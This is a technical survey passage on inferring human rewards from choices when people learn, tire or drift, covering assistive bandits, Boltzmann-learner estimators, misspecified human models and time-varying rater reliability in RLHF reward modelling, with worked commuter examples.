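An observer who can act may also influence what the person learns. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), a person requests an option in each round, and a robot then decides which option she gets. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests. The performance measure is regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with always getting the best option.

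Helping someone who already knows what she wants is easy. If she requests the best option more often than any other, the robot can always provide her most frequent request so far. For a commuter who asks for the river route on 88% of mornings and values it 1 unit more than the road, the paper's bound limits the robot's expected total regret to 2.8, no matter how long the robot helps her.

The same robot can fail a learner. Suppose the road is always worth 0.5, while the river is worth 1 on 70% of mornings and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.7. The commuter knows the road's value and tries the river first, then always asks for the route with the better average so far. With probability 0.3, her first river walk is a bad one. She then asks for the road every morning, and the robot soon provides nothing else. She gets 0.2 less per morning on average than the river would give her, and never finds out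 that the river is better. Her mistake repeats because it prevents the experience that would correct it, whereas independent errors around a known value would not.

The robot can fix this by occasionally sending her along each route, less and less often but never stopping entirely. Her averages then approach the true values, and she comes to request the river most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone whose most frequent request is the option with the best average to date.

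They also found that a person who learns badly can be easy to help. Under the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", she repeats an option that was just rewarded and otherwise switches to another. If the river gave a reward of 1 on 70% of mornings and the road on 50%, she would take the river only 62.5% of the time, and she would never improve. But the robot can infer exactly whether her last choice was rewarded from whether she asks to stay or to switch. It can therefore apply the best known strategy as though it had seen the rewards. This advantage shrinks when the robot can't override her requests, because every switch she asks for is then carried out.

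Chan and colleagues trained robots to help people who followed various rules in simulations with four options and fifty rounds. The table shows how much reward the robot added compared with leaving the person alone.

| Person's actual rule | Robot knows the rule | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes she knows the best option but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy (best average so far, with 10% random picks) | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
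| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks options as often as they seem likely to be best) | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options) | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help for four of the five rules. The losses in the last row are partly due to imperfect training, since a robot that granted every request would have scored 0.

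Assuming the wrong learning rule could also do harm: a robot that assumed Thompson sampling left an ε-greedy person 2.18 worse off. This is less encouraging than the tolerance that Giles and Chan found for λ, and suggests that the distance between the assumed rule and the real one matters. The robot that assumed ε-greedy learning helped all four of the less capable learners, but nobody has shown that it would help real people, whose rules may resemble none of these.

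Passive inference had the same problem. For three of the five rules, after only five choices, an observer who treated the person as informed gave the true payoffs a lower probability density than the prior did. An observer who knew the rule always did better than the prior, though only slightly for Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit.

### What a learner's choices can guarantee

Each method so far assumes a particular learning rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. One such assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning her average regret per choice approaches zero. Her total regret after T choices is then at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T.

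That is enough to find her best option. After each choice, the observer can predict that the option she just took is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. Anyone who acts on these predictions copies her previous choice each time, so their total regret is at most 1 + f(T) if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

But it is not enough to learn how much she likes anything else. The proof uses a learner who turns left, toward the river, every morning. She has no regret if the river is worth 1 and the road 0, and none if both are worth 0.5. Her record is the same in both cases, however long it gets. Each route's value differs by 0.5 between the two cases, so any estimate of it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Guessing 0.75 for the river and 0.25 for the road achieves this minimum.

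The result covers learners in general, including one who settles on an option immediately by luck. A learner known to explore may reveal much more. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies how to estimate all the payoffs in a bandit task from a single low-regret demonstrator. Under many efficient exploration rules, the learner tries a worse option a number of times roughly proportional to 1 over the square of its shortfall from the best option. An option that is worse by 0.5 then gets about four times as many tries as one that is worse by 1, so the observer can infer the shortfalls from the counts.

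The alternative in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses at a constant β according to estimates r̂_t that approach the true reward. Because β is finite, she never quite stops taking any option. The observer can then use a simple averaging estimator. Let p_t(a) be the share of her choices before time t that went to option a. The estimate is the reward function under which an informed chooser would produce exactly these shares:

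R_t(a) = (1/β) [log p_t(a) − (1/n) Σ_b log p_t(b)] + σ/n,

where n is the number of options and σ is the sum of their values. The observer fixes σ by convention, because choices reveal only differences. With two routes, the estimated difference is the log-odds of the shares divided by β.

The researchers name two sources of error in the estimate. Predictor–learner error arises because the shares differ by chance from her average choice probabilities. Learner–oracle error arises because she was still learning, so those probabilities differ from an informed person's.

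The next table is for a commuter with β = 2 who starts without a preference and, on morning t, underestimates the true difference of 1 by 1/√t. The third column gives the observer's estimate if the shares matched the commuter's average probabilities exactly, so the estimate's distance from 1 is the learner–oracle error.

| Mornings observed | Difference she believes in by then | Observer's estimate without chance | Typical error due to chance |
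|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The observer's estimate lags behind the learner's beliefs because the first mornings count as much as the recent ones. Dropping the first few weeks would reduce the learner–oracle error but increase random error.

The researchers prove a bound on the sum of the observer's errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

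Σ_t ‖R_t − R*‖ ≤ (2/β) Σ_t (1/κ_t) √(2 log(2n(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + Σ_t (1/κ_t) f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

Here R* is the true reward, ‖R_t − R*‖ is the largest error in the value of any option, and f now limits the sum of the learner's own errors. The first sum measures the error between the predictor and the learner, and the second measures the error between the learner and the oracle. If f(T) grows like √T, the first sum grows like √(T log T) and the second like √T, so the average error per choice approaches zero.

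κ_t is the smallest probability of any option, either in the observed shares or for a fully informed person. It is 0.12 for the commuter at β = 2 but only 0.000045 at β = 10. The more reliable she is, the longer the observer may have to wait for evidence about the options she dislikes. The sums also start only after she has tried every option.

The bound is very loose in this example. After a hundred mornings at β = 2, with δ = 0.05, the first term alone allows an error of 3.6 in the value of a route, while the typical chance error is about 0.07. The proof therefore shows that the estimator eventually works, but gives little guidance on how much to trust a short record.

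A version for sequences of decisions estimates the action values Q in each state instead of the rewards. It gives less weight to errors in states that the learner rarely visits, because the observer has little evidence about those states.

Both versions assume that β is constant and that the observer knows it. A wrong β would rescale every estimated difference, and more data wouldn't correct it. If β rises while she learns, the shares reflect both the rise in β and the change in her beliefs, but the estimator attributes everything to her beliefs. The researchers point out that the Boltzmann rule with a constant β is not a model of exploration. They add that a β that grows without limit could represent a learner who explores less and less, though their guarantee does not cover that case.

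They conjecture that some algorithm can keep the total KL divergence between predicted and true choice probabilities below a constant times β√(nT). They also conjecture a similar bound for sequences of decisions, with a factor that depends on the numbers of states and actions. The averaging bound already implies that these divergences become small on average, since accurate values give accurate probabilities. The conjectured bounds would also cover the time before the learner has tried everything, and they wouldn't get worse when one option is very rare. It is not yet known whether the results carry over to rewards that vary by chance, as the commuter's river mornings do, or how much an observer could gain by choosing what the learner experiences.

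## How assumptions about time change the inferred reward

Practice, fatigue, lapses and learning can produce similar patterns in a record of choices, so the observer often has to assume which of them caused the pattern. When the record is short, that assumption can determine which option the person seems to prefer.

### One record, opposite conclusions

Suppose a commuter chooses between the river path and the road nineteen times. In her first five choices she takes the river four times and the road once. In the other fourteen she takes the river five times and the road nine times. The observer starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the river is better by 1 and that the road is better by 1.

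As before, each river trip adds β_t to the log-odds for the river and each road trip subtracts it. If β has one value early and another late, the log-odds are

β_early (4 − 1) + β_late (5 − 9) = 3β_early − 4β_late.

| Assumption | β early | β late | Log-odds for the river | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | −1 | Road, by 2.7 to 1 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | River, by about 181 to 1 |
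| Practice | 0.2 | 2 | −7.4 | Road, by about 1,600 to 1 |

A smaller drift would also overturn the constant-β conclusion. The river has the higher inferred reward whenever β_early is more than 4/3 of β_late, so a fall in β of just over a quarter is enough, though the difference in reward is then small.

An observer who can't tell fatigue from practice can average over the two paths. The next table gives the probability of the whole record, in millionths, under each combination.

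| | River better | Road better |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 2.74 | 0.015 |
| Practice | 0.0001 | 0.173 |

With equal prior weight on the two paths, the odds are about 14.5 to 1 that she prefers the river. Fatigue fits better because her early choices were more consistent. She took the same route in 80% of the first five and only 64% of the last fourteen. If she preferred the road and was choosing at β = 2 by then, five of those fourteen choices were mistakes, when we would expect fewer than two.

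The prior over how the person's rationality changes still matters. If the observer initially considers practice more than about 16 times as likely as fatigue, they will still infer that the person prefers the road. That prior would be reasonable if the person moved to the area last week, but strange if they had walked to work for years.

Some records point the same way on every path of a given kind. Let S_t be the river's lead over the road after t choices. Rearranging the sum gives

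log-odds for the river = Σ_{t<T} (β_t − β_{t+1}) S_t + β_T S_T.

If she can only tire, β_t − β_{t+1} is never negative. So if the river stays ahead throughout the running count, the observer infers that she prefers it, however she tires. To check whether the conclusion also holds if she improves with practice, the observer counts backwards from the last choice. In the nineteen-choice record, the river leads early but trails by one at the end, so the inferred preference depends on how steeply she tires.

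### β as the weight of a choice

In each of these calculations, β_t weights the evidence from choice t. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* likewise describes adjusting β as "reweighting observations by their expected fidelity".

A careful choice moves the log-odds further than a careless one and is more likely to move them in the right direction. On average, a choice at β = 2 adds 1.52 to the log-odds for the true preference, while a choice at β = 0.2 adds 0.02, so it would take about 76 careless choices to match one careful one.

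The same weights appear when the observer estimates how much a person cares about several features at once. If the value of an option is w · x, where x lists its features, the best-fitting w satisfies

Σ_t β_t [x_t − E_t(x)] = 0,

where x_t holds the features of the option she chose at time t and E_t(x) is the average that the model predicts. Each bracket is a surprise, the gap between what she did and what the model expected, and β_t sets how much that surprise counts.

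### When the order follows the topic

More data would eventually correct the error in the first case. A commuter who prefers the river route takes it more than half the time at every positive β, so it must be the more common choice in a long enough record. A second kind of error persists however much data the observer collects.

Suppose a survey asks the commuter about routes and then about cafés. Her preferred route and her preferred café each have a reward 1 higher than the alternative. She answers the route questions at β = 2 and the café questions at β = 0.5, so she picks the better route 88% of the time and the better café 62% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 2 and 0.5, so an observer who assumes a constant β concludes that the route matters four times as much to her as the café, when the two matter equally.

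An unknown β cancels from the ratio of two rewards only when it multiplies both, as in a question that trades minutes against money. When separate blocks of questions cover separate topics, β can differ between the blocks. The inferred ratio is then the true ratio times the ratio of the two values of β, which can put the two rewards in the wrong order. If her favourite café were better by 2, the log-odds would be 2 and 1, and the observer would think that routes matter twice as much as cafés when they matter half as much. A council that could afford to keep open only the river path or the café would then keep the path, although she values the café more. Asking a thousand more people doesn't correct the error if they all answer the questions in the same order and tire in the same way.

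Methods that filter out errors can also work less well when the errors depend on the content of the question. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers who compared pairs of movements by simulated robots. They reversed 10% to 40% of the answers, either at random or depending on the movements, for instance more often when the two looked alike. A leading method for filtering out random errors did much worse under some of the content-dependent kinds, and methods with no filter outperformed it in most settings. A plausible reason is that the filter detects isolated surprises, whereas errors that cluster on one kind of comparison resemble a preference. The results varied by task, though. For a simulated walker, the filter handled errors tied to the size of the joint forces better than random errors.

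### What mixing the order repairs

Now suppose the survey mixes the topics, so that the commuter answers half the questions on each topic at β = 2 and half at β = 0.5. The routes differ in reward by 1 and the cafés by 2.

| Topic | True difference | Share correct at β = 2 | Share correct at β = 0.5 | Overall share | Log-odds of the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
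| Cafés | 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.79 |

An observer who assumes a constant β now gets the order right but estimates the ratio as 1 to 1.6 instead of 1 to 2. The order stays correct for any mixture of positive β values, provided both topics get the same mixture, because a larger difference raises the share of correct answers at every β. The ratio shrinks because she makes about 94% of her errors on the cafés, the easier topic, in the tired half. The observer's estimate for a large difference therefore mostly reflects her β when tired, while the estimate for a small difference reflects her β in both halves.

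Mixing both topics into each half also lets the observer correct the remaining error by fitting a separate β to each half, which recovers the ratio of 1 to 2. The observer cannot do this when each topic has its own half, because the answers are then consistent with either a change in β or a difference in importance.

### A noise path that explains too much

An observer could let β take any value at any time instead of holding it constant. Suppose β can be any number from 0 upwards in each part of the nineteen-choice record, and the observer uses the best-fitting values under each hypothesis. If she prefers the river, these are 1.39 early and 0 late. If she prefers the road, they are 0 early and 0.59 late. The river then leads by only 1.5 to 1, so nearly all of the 181 to 1 lead came from assuming a steep decline in β rather than from her choices.

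With a flexible path for β, an observer can also mistake a real change of preference for a change in rationality. Suppose she chose at β = 1 throughout but came to prefer the road after her fifth trip. This explanation makes the record 2.4 times as probable as steep fatigue with a lasting preference for the river does. An observer who assumes a fixed reward never considers this possibility, so they attribute the late road trips to fatigue and keep recommending the river to someone who no longer prefers it.

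A complete reversal of her preference can be distinguished from fatigue, because no β ≥ 0 makes her take her favourite route less than half the time. If she now takes the road on 73% of mornings, the fatigue account fits best at β = 0, which predicts that she takes each route half the time. Each further choice then adds 0.11 on average to the log-odds that she has changed her mind, so 27 choices are enough for odds of about 20 to 1. If her preference only weakens, choices between a single pair of routes can't distinguish that from fatigue.

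Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, study the extreme case, in which every comparison has its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The answer matches the person's true preference with probability w, and is the opposite otherwise. At w = 1/2 the answer carries no information, as at β = 0. They point out that a model with one weight per comparison is saturated, meaning that it is flexible enough to fit any record. They can learn from the answers only because they penalize weights below 1, which amounts to assuming that most answers are reliable.

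They also prove that this freedom leads to errors even when the observer already knows what the person prefers. If the log-odds of her true preference are d, and a reversed answer is as likely beforehand as a faithful one, the best possible test for a reversal is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). For d = 2 that is 12%. To find every reversal among n comparisons, the log-odds have to grow in proportion to log n. For a thousand comparisons they have to be about 7, and a person with log-odds that high would make only about one mistake in a thousand when answering faithfully.

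Grouping choices into blocks requires less data, but the estimates can still be imprecise. Suppose the commuter makes fifty choices at β = 2 and fifty at β = 0.5 between routes that differ by 1 in reward. An observer who knows where the first block ends will estimate that β fell by a factor of 4, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 14. Splitting each block in two would widen the interval for every comparison between blocks.

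### How wrong can a model of the person be?

Assuming the wrong noise path is one way to get the model of a person wrong. Two groups of researchers have studied how much harm a wrong model does in general, and their answers seem at first to conflict.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares a person's true reward parameters θ* with the estimate θ̃ from an observer who fits the wrong model by maximum likelihood. It measures the model's error by the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. The first theorem covers continuous actions, such as the pressure on a pedal. For any record of actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. This happens even though the record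 contains only her most likely actions.

In the proof, she greatly overuses a very narrow band of actions around exactly the ones in the record. The band is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but the observer, who doesn't know about it, misreads every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the overuse has to fit the record and actions right next to the recorded ones remain improbable.

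Their second theorem is more hopeful:

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downward as the parameters change, and it must be positive for both the real and the assumed behaviour. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises must not become more likely again later. If so, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

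The condition has to hold in every state and for every direction in which the parameters can change, so it fails in a survey where the route questions reveal nothing about cafés. D is also a poor measure of how much error a changing β causes in the inferred rewards. Suppose two topics each have a reward difference of 1 and the observer assumes β = 1. If the commuter answers one topic at β = 2 and the other at β = 0.5, the observer infers differences of 2 and 0.5. If she answers half the questions on each topic at each β, the observer infers 1.11 for both. D is 0.048 in both designs, but the squared error is 1.25 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

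Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations. In grid worlds, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a more valuable goal. Some simulated people overestimated their control over their movements, and others discounted the future too heavily. In a moon-landing game, some pilots misjudged the engine and others hadn't finished training. In all these cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to D. However, each partly trained pilot stayed at one stage of training for the whole record, so the experiment doesn't test inference from someone who improves over time. Giles and Chan's grid experiment did test this, and an observer who ignored learning barely improved on the prior.

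The researchers also recorded landing attempts by ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained one program to imitate all ten and used it as a stand-in for the true human. The inferred reward improved steadily as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward this program. The result is encouraging but limited, because a program trained on everyone's pooled landings can't show how any one person changed.

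Skalse and Abate ask a different question in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the observer knows the exact choice probabilities and assumes the Boltzmann model. Which departures from the model leave the conclusion completely intact? Their answer depends on how much the observer wants to conclude:

- **The best policy.** The observer recovers it for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often in every state.
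- **The ranking of all policies.** A wrong β leaves it intact, provided the true β is the same in every state, but no other mistake does.

In the survey on routes and cafés, the observer correctly learns which route and which café she prefers, because she picks them most often at any positive β. But her β differs between the topics, so the second guarantee doesn't apply, and the observer gets the trade-off between routes and cafés wrong.

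Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition rule can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping can be arbitrarily large, so in the muddy path example with γ = 0.9, mud worth −1 followed by a garden worth 3 produces the same behaviour as mud worth 899 followed by a garden worth −997. Both pairs make the path worth 1.7. If the person's γ is really 0.91, the first pair makes the path worth 1.73 and the second makes it worth −8.27.

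This explains most of the apparent conflict. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the error in the inferred reward that shrinks as the error in the discount factor shrinks, but they assume that a single reward fits the record best. Their simulated observers estimated only one number, such as the value of the goal, so they could not infer that a garden was worth −997. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best fit is rare in practice, that Hong and colleagues hardly examine the condition on c, and that two rewards with similar parameters can still recommend very different behaviour. These objections are fair, but an observer with a few meaningful parameters and a prior that excludes enormous values is much safer than the worst case.

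Skalse and Abate show that under any continuous model of choice, people who behave almost identically can have opposite rewards, so a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. At β = 1, a commuter who prefers the river by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the road by 0.01 takes the river 49.75% of the time. But the proof relies on rewards close to zero, as they acknowledge, and confusing these two commuters would leave either of them barely worse off.

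Later work mostly confirms that a wrong but constant β does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch causes very little loss. In a simulated test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), making the answers slightly noisier did not affect the result, but halving β, which lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 75%, made it worse. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that, when data is scarce, assuming too low a β is better than assuming too high a β.

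*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses examples whose rewards are known to train a program to predict rewards from imperfect behaviour, without a hand-chosen model of the person. For people who tire or improve, the examples would have to include the same kind of change, or the program would learn the wrong weights for early and late choices.

### Designing a study against drift

The worked cases suggest that the simplest precaution, before collecting any data, is to keep the order of questions independent of their topic. Shuffling the questions separately for each person achieves this on average, but one person's short survey can still be unbalanced. With ten questions on each of two topics, a random shuffle puts seven or more questions from one topic into the first half 18% of the time. If β is 2 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, a seven-to-three split makes one of two equal reward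 differences appear 1.7 times as large as the other. It is safer to put five questions from each topic in each half and shuffle only within the halves. Neither method helps with the nineteen choices, where she faced the same question every time.

Repeating questions helps there if they are repeated when the rival explanations predict different choices. More questions at the end of a tiring session would mostly add noise. Suppose the observer asks the commuter again after a good rest. If she prefers the river and was tired, she will now choose it 88% of the time. If she prefers the road and had been getting better at choosing, she will choose the river only 12% of the time, and if she changed her mind, 27%. A single river choice multiplies the odds of fatigue over practice by 7.4 and over a change of mind by 3.3, so a few rested choices can outweigh the earlier record.

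Asking a person the same question again can show that their answers are unstable, but it doesn't always show why. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical content. One person scored an AI system's neutral reply to a question about a celebrity at 87 and later at 54. The paper attributes 57% of such cases to the lack of any real opinion, and only one case to a genuine preference that had changed. The cases without a real opinion often involved trivial content, such as a greeting. An observer who lowered β after every inconsistent pair would sometimes mistake indifference for carelessness. Repeating a question is most useful when the person's other answers show a clear preference on it.

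*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter drift in people's judgements. The calibration questions have to be spread through the whole session, and there have to be enough of them. If the correct answer is better by 1, a person answers correctly 88% of the time at β = 2 and 62% of the time at β = 0.5. Even with twenty questions in each half of the session, that difference is only about two standard errors.

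*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalysed an image-labelling task in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 pictures, with ten attention checks along the way. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second for 18 people, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. One person got nine of the ten checks right even though their accuracy dropped to about 15% for a stretch in the middle before recovering. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, which rules out harder pictures as the cause.

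The pass mark of 75%, or eight checks out of ten, explains some of this. Someone who is right 95% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second would pass about 89% of the time if the checks were as hard as the pictures, and more often if they were easier. A single total also does not show when the failures happened, so the observer should score the checks separately for each part of the session. The 18 cases are under 1% of the group, so they do not show that large drops are common. Chance may have produced a few of them, since a person who is right 80% of the time throughout has about a 3% chance of such a drop.

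Finally, the observer can compare rival models by how well they predict choices they were not fitted to. The candidates should include a constant β, a changing β with a fixed reward, and a constant β with a changing reward. If the last is left out, a change in the person's reward can be wrongly fitted as a change in β. If β is 2 in one half of the record and 0.5 in the other, and the options differ in reward by 1, the correct β path beats the best constant β by an average of 0.046 per choice in log-probability, so it takes about 65 held-out choices to favour the correct path by 20 to 1.

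Which choices to hold out depends on the question. Leaving out scattered choices tests whether a model describes the session, and leaving out the final stretch tests whether the model's trend continues. Leaving out whole pairs of options tests whether the inferred values carry over to new comparisons. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) holds out pairs in this way to study the film preferences of language models. It fits a Boltzmann-type model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicts the remaining fifth, repeating this for a total of five rounds.

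*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared its choice model with a baseline that used only how often each player made each choice. The model predicted held-out choices better than the baseline in all 38 cases, and games simulated from the model reproduced the players' typical losses.

Predicting behavior well in one setting doesn't confirm the inferred reward, because the maximum-entropy model can also fit people who don't choose the way it assumes, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. The observer learns more by testing the predictions in a held-out setting where the rival rewards imply different actions, such as the junction once the garden is closed.

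## Raters whose reliability changes while they judge AI outputs

Developers of language models infer reward functions from millions of human judgements, most of them about which of two replies is better. The people who make these judgements, called raters or annotators, are usually paid workers who judge one pair after another. Practice, fatigue and lapses of attention could therefore affect the inferred rewards.

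### From judgements to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, RLHF. Developers first train a language model on examples of good replies. Raters then see a prompt x with two replies and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which assigns a single number, r(x, y), to a reply y. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs this number. Finally, the developers train the original language model to produce replies with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

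The reward model's training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply y_w to reply y_l as

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and β = 1 for every rater at every moment. Training minimises the loss −Σ_i log σ(d_i), where d_i is the reward of the reply that the rater chose in comparison i minus the reward of the one she rejected.

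To let reliability vary, we can give rater j her own β at each time t:

L = −Σ_i log σ(β_{j,t} d_i),

where j and t are the rater and time of comparison i. Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, a judgement pushes d_i upward with a strength of β(1 − σ(βd_i)), which is β times the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer.

| Current reward difference in favour of the chosen reply | Push at β = 0.5 | Push at β = 1 | Push at β = 2 |
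|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

If the reward model gives both replies the same score, a judgement's influence is proportional to β. A judgement that contradicts the reward model has over five times as much influence at β = 2 as at β = 0.5. A judgement that agrees with the model has less influence at β = 2, because the model already gave that answer a 98% probability and the judgement changes it little.

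An error in β also affects the last stage of training. In the ideal case, that stage multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in their learned rewards and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters judge coding questions in the morning at β = 2 and medical questions in the evening at β = 0.5, and the better reply's true reward is always higher by 1. A standard reward model learns a difference of 2 for coding and 0.5 for medicine. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better reply by 55 for coding and by 2.7 for medicine. If the reward model used the right β for each judgement, both factors would be 7.4.

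Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the judgements, without a separate reward model. Its reward is λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π and π_ref are the reply's probabilities under the new and original language models. The rater's reliability β_{j,t} can multiply the reward difference here too. Papers on DPO usually write β for λ, but that β is unrelated to β_{j,t}.

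### Little evidence on how raters change

Few studies have measured whether the same person becomes more or less reliable while judging AI replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close, as it had ten people judge the same pairs of replies again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

That figure doesn't show that anyone's β changed. If we ignore ties, a rater who picks the better reply with a constant probability of 0.8 will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement was low for replies that people had called only "slightly better", as the Boltzmann model predicts for small value differences.

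Other judgements of AI replies can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were, then rated the pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But they were judging similarity, which doesn't require a preference.

Studies of other labelling tasks have found several kinds of change. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three people. The longer runs may mean that people had stopped deliberating, or that the later texts were less varied.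 In a mammography study that Mou and colleagues cite, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

People can also change their standards without becoming noisier. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrasing in research papers. One of them labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking only for fatigue within a session would have missed the change.

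Response times could help identify some changes in a rater's reliability. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one reply over the other builds up at an average rate equal to the reward difference v, with random fluctuations, and the rater answers when it reaches a or −a. The paper fixes a at 1/2, which gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and proves that choices combined with response times give more information about the reward than choices alone.

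If the boundary can move, β equals 2a and the average response time is (a/v) tanh(av). Suppose the better reply is better by 1. A rater with a = 1 chooses it 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. If she begins to hurry and a falls to 0.25, she chooses it 62% of the time and takes 0.06 units. A patient rater (a = 1) who prefers it by only 0.25 would also choose it 62% of the time, but take 0.98 units. Response times can therefore distinguish hurry from a weak preference. They are less useful for distinguishing fatigue from a weak preference, because a tired rater who absorbs less of each reply may also slow down.

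### A proposed audit of rater state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, are concerned with a different change. In their framework, a rater's state s includes her mood and attention, and it alters the rewards themselves:

P_s(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)).

They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that immediately and unconditionally validate the user's emotions over replies that move on to advice. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by δ, that reply's overall share of judgements rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47, and the learned reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. With λ = 0.1, the last stage of training would then multiply the odds of the validating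 reply by 3.3.

A change in β can't produce this shift, because a rater with no preference between the replies chooses each half the time at every β. Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift. Shared working conditions can also make raters' judgements correlated, leaving less independent evidence. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

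Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f, δ and the correlation as illustrations, so none of these figures comes from measurements of real raters. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they leave open whether people who compare AI replies work under similar conditions. Testing whether a rater's preference for validation grows with her exposure to distressing material would require records that only the companies hold.

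A planned pilot study would compare how three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, respond to 200 prompts. It would not measure raters, and GPT-4o, another AI system, supplied preference judgements for training the model, so even a clear result would reveal little about people under strain.

Under the framework, evidence against the hypothesis would include choices that stay stable over time after controlling for the topic, the model version and the instructions. Public datasets often include timestamps, but they identify raters less reliably and rarely record breaks or time on task. Those gaps also make it difficult to estimate β_{j,t}.

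### Methods that estimate reliability

Most methods give each rater a single reliability for all her answers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models with one β per rater, and extensions where β depends on the type of prompt or the rater's background. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets a rater's β as her level of commitment, while *Labels have Human Values* (2026) fits a temperature to each group of values that may lie behind a judgement. None of these models makes β depend on when the rater answered, though one could add time since the start of a session as another explanatory variable.

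*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards and reliability together, without using questions with known answers. Its algorithm alternates between updating each worker's reliability, β, from the current rewards and updating the rewards from the current β values. β ranges from −1, for workers who systematically choose the worse item, to 1. To fix the scale, the algorithm keeps the average reward at 0 and the root-mean-square reward at 1.

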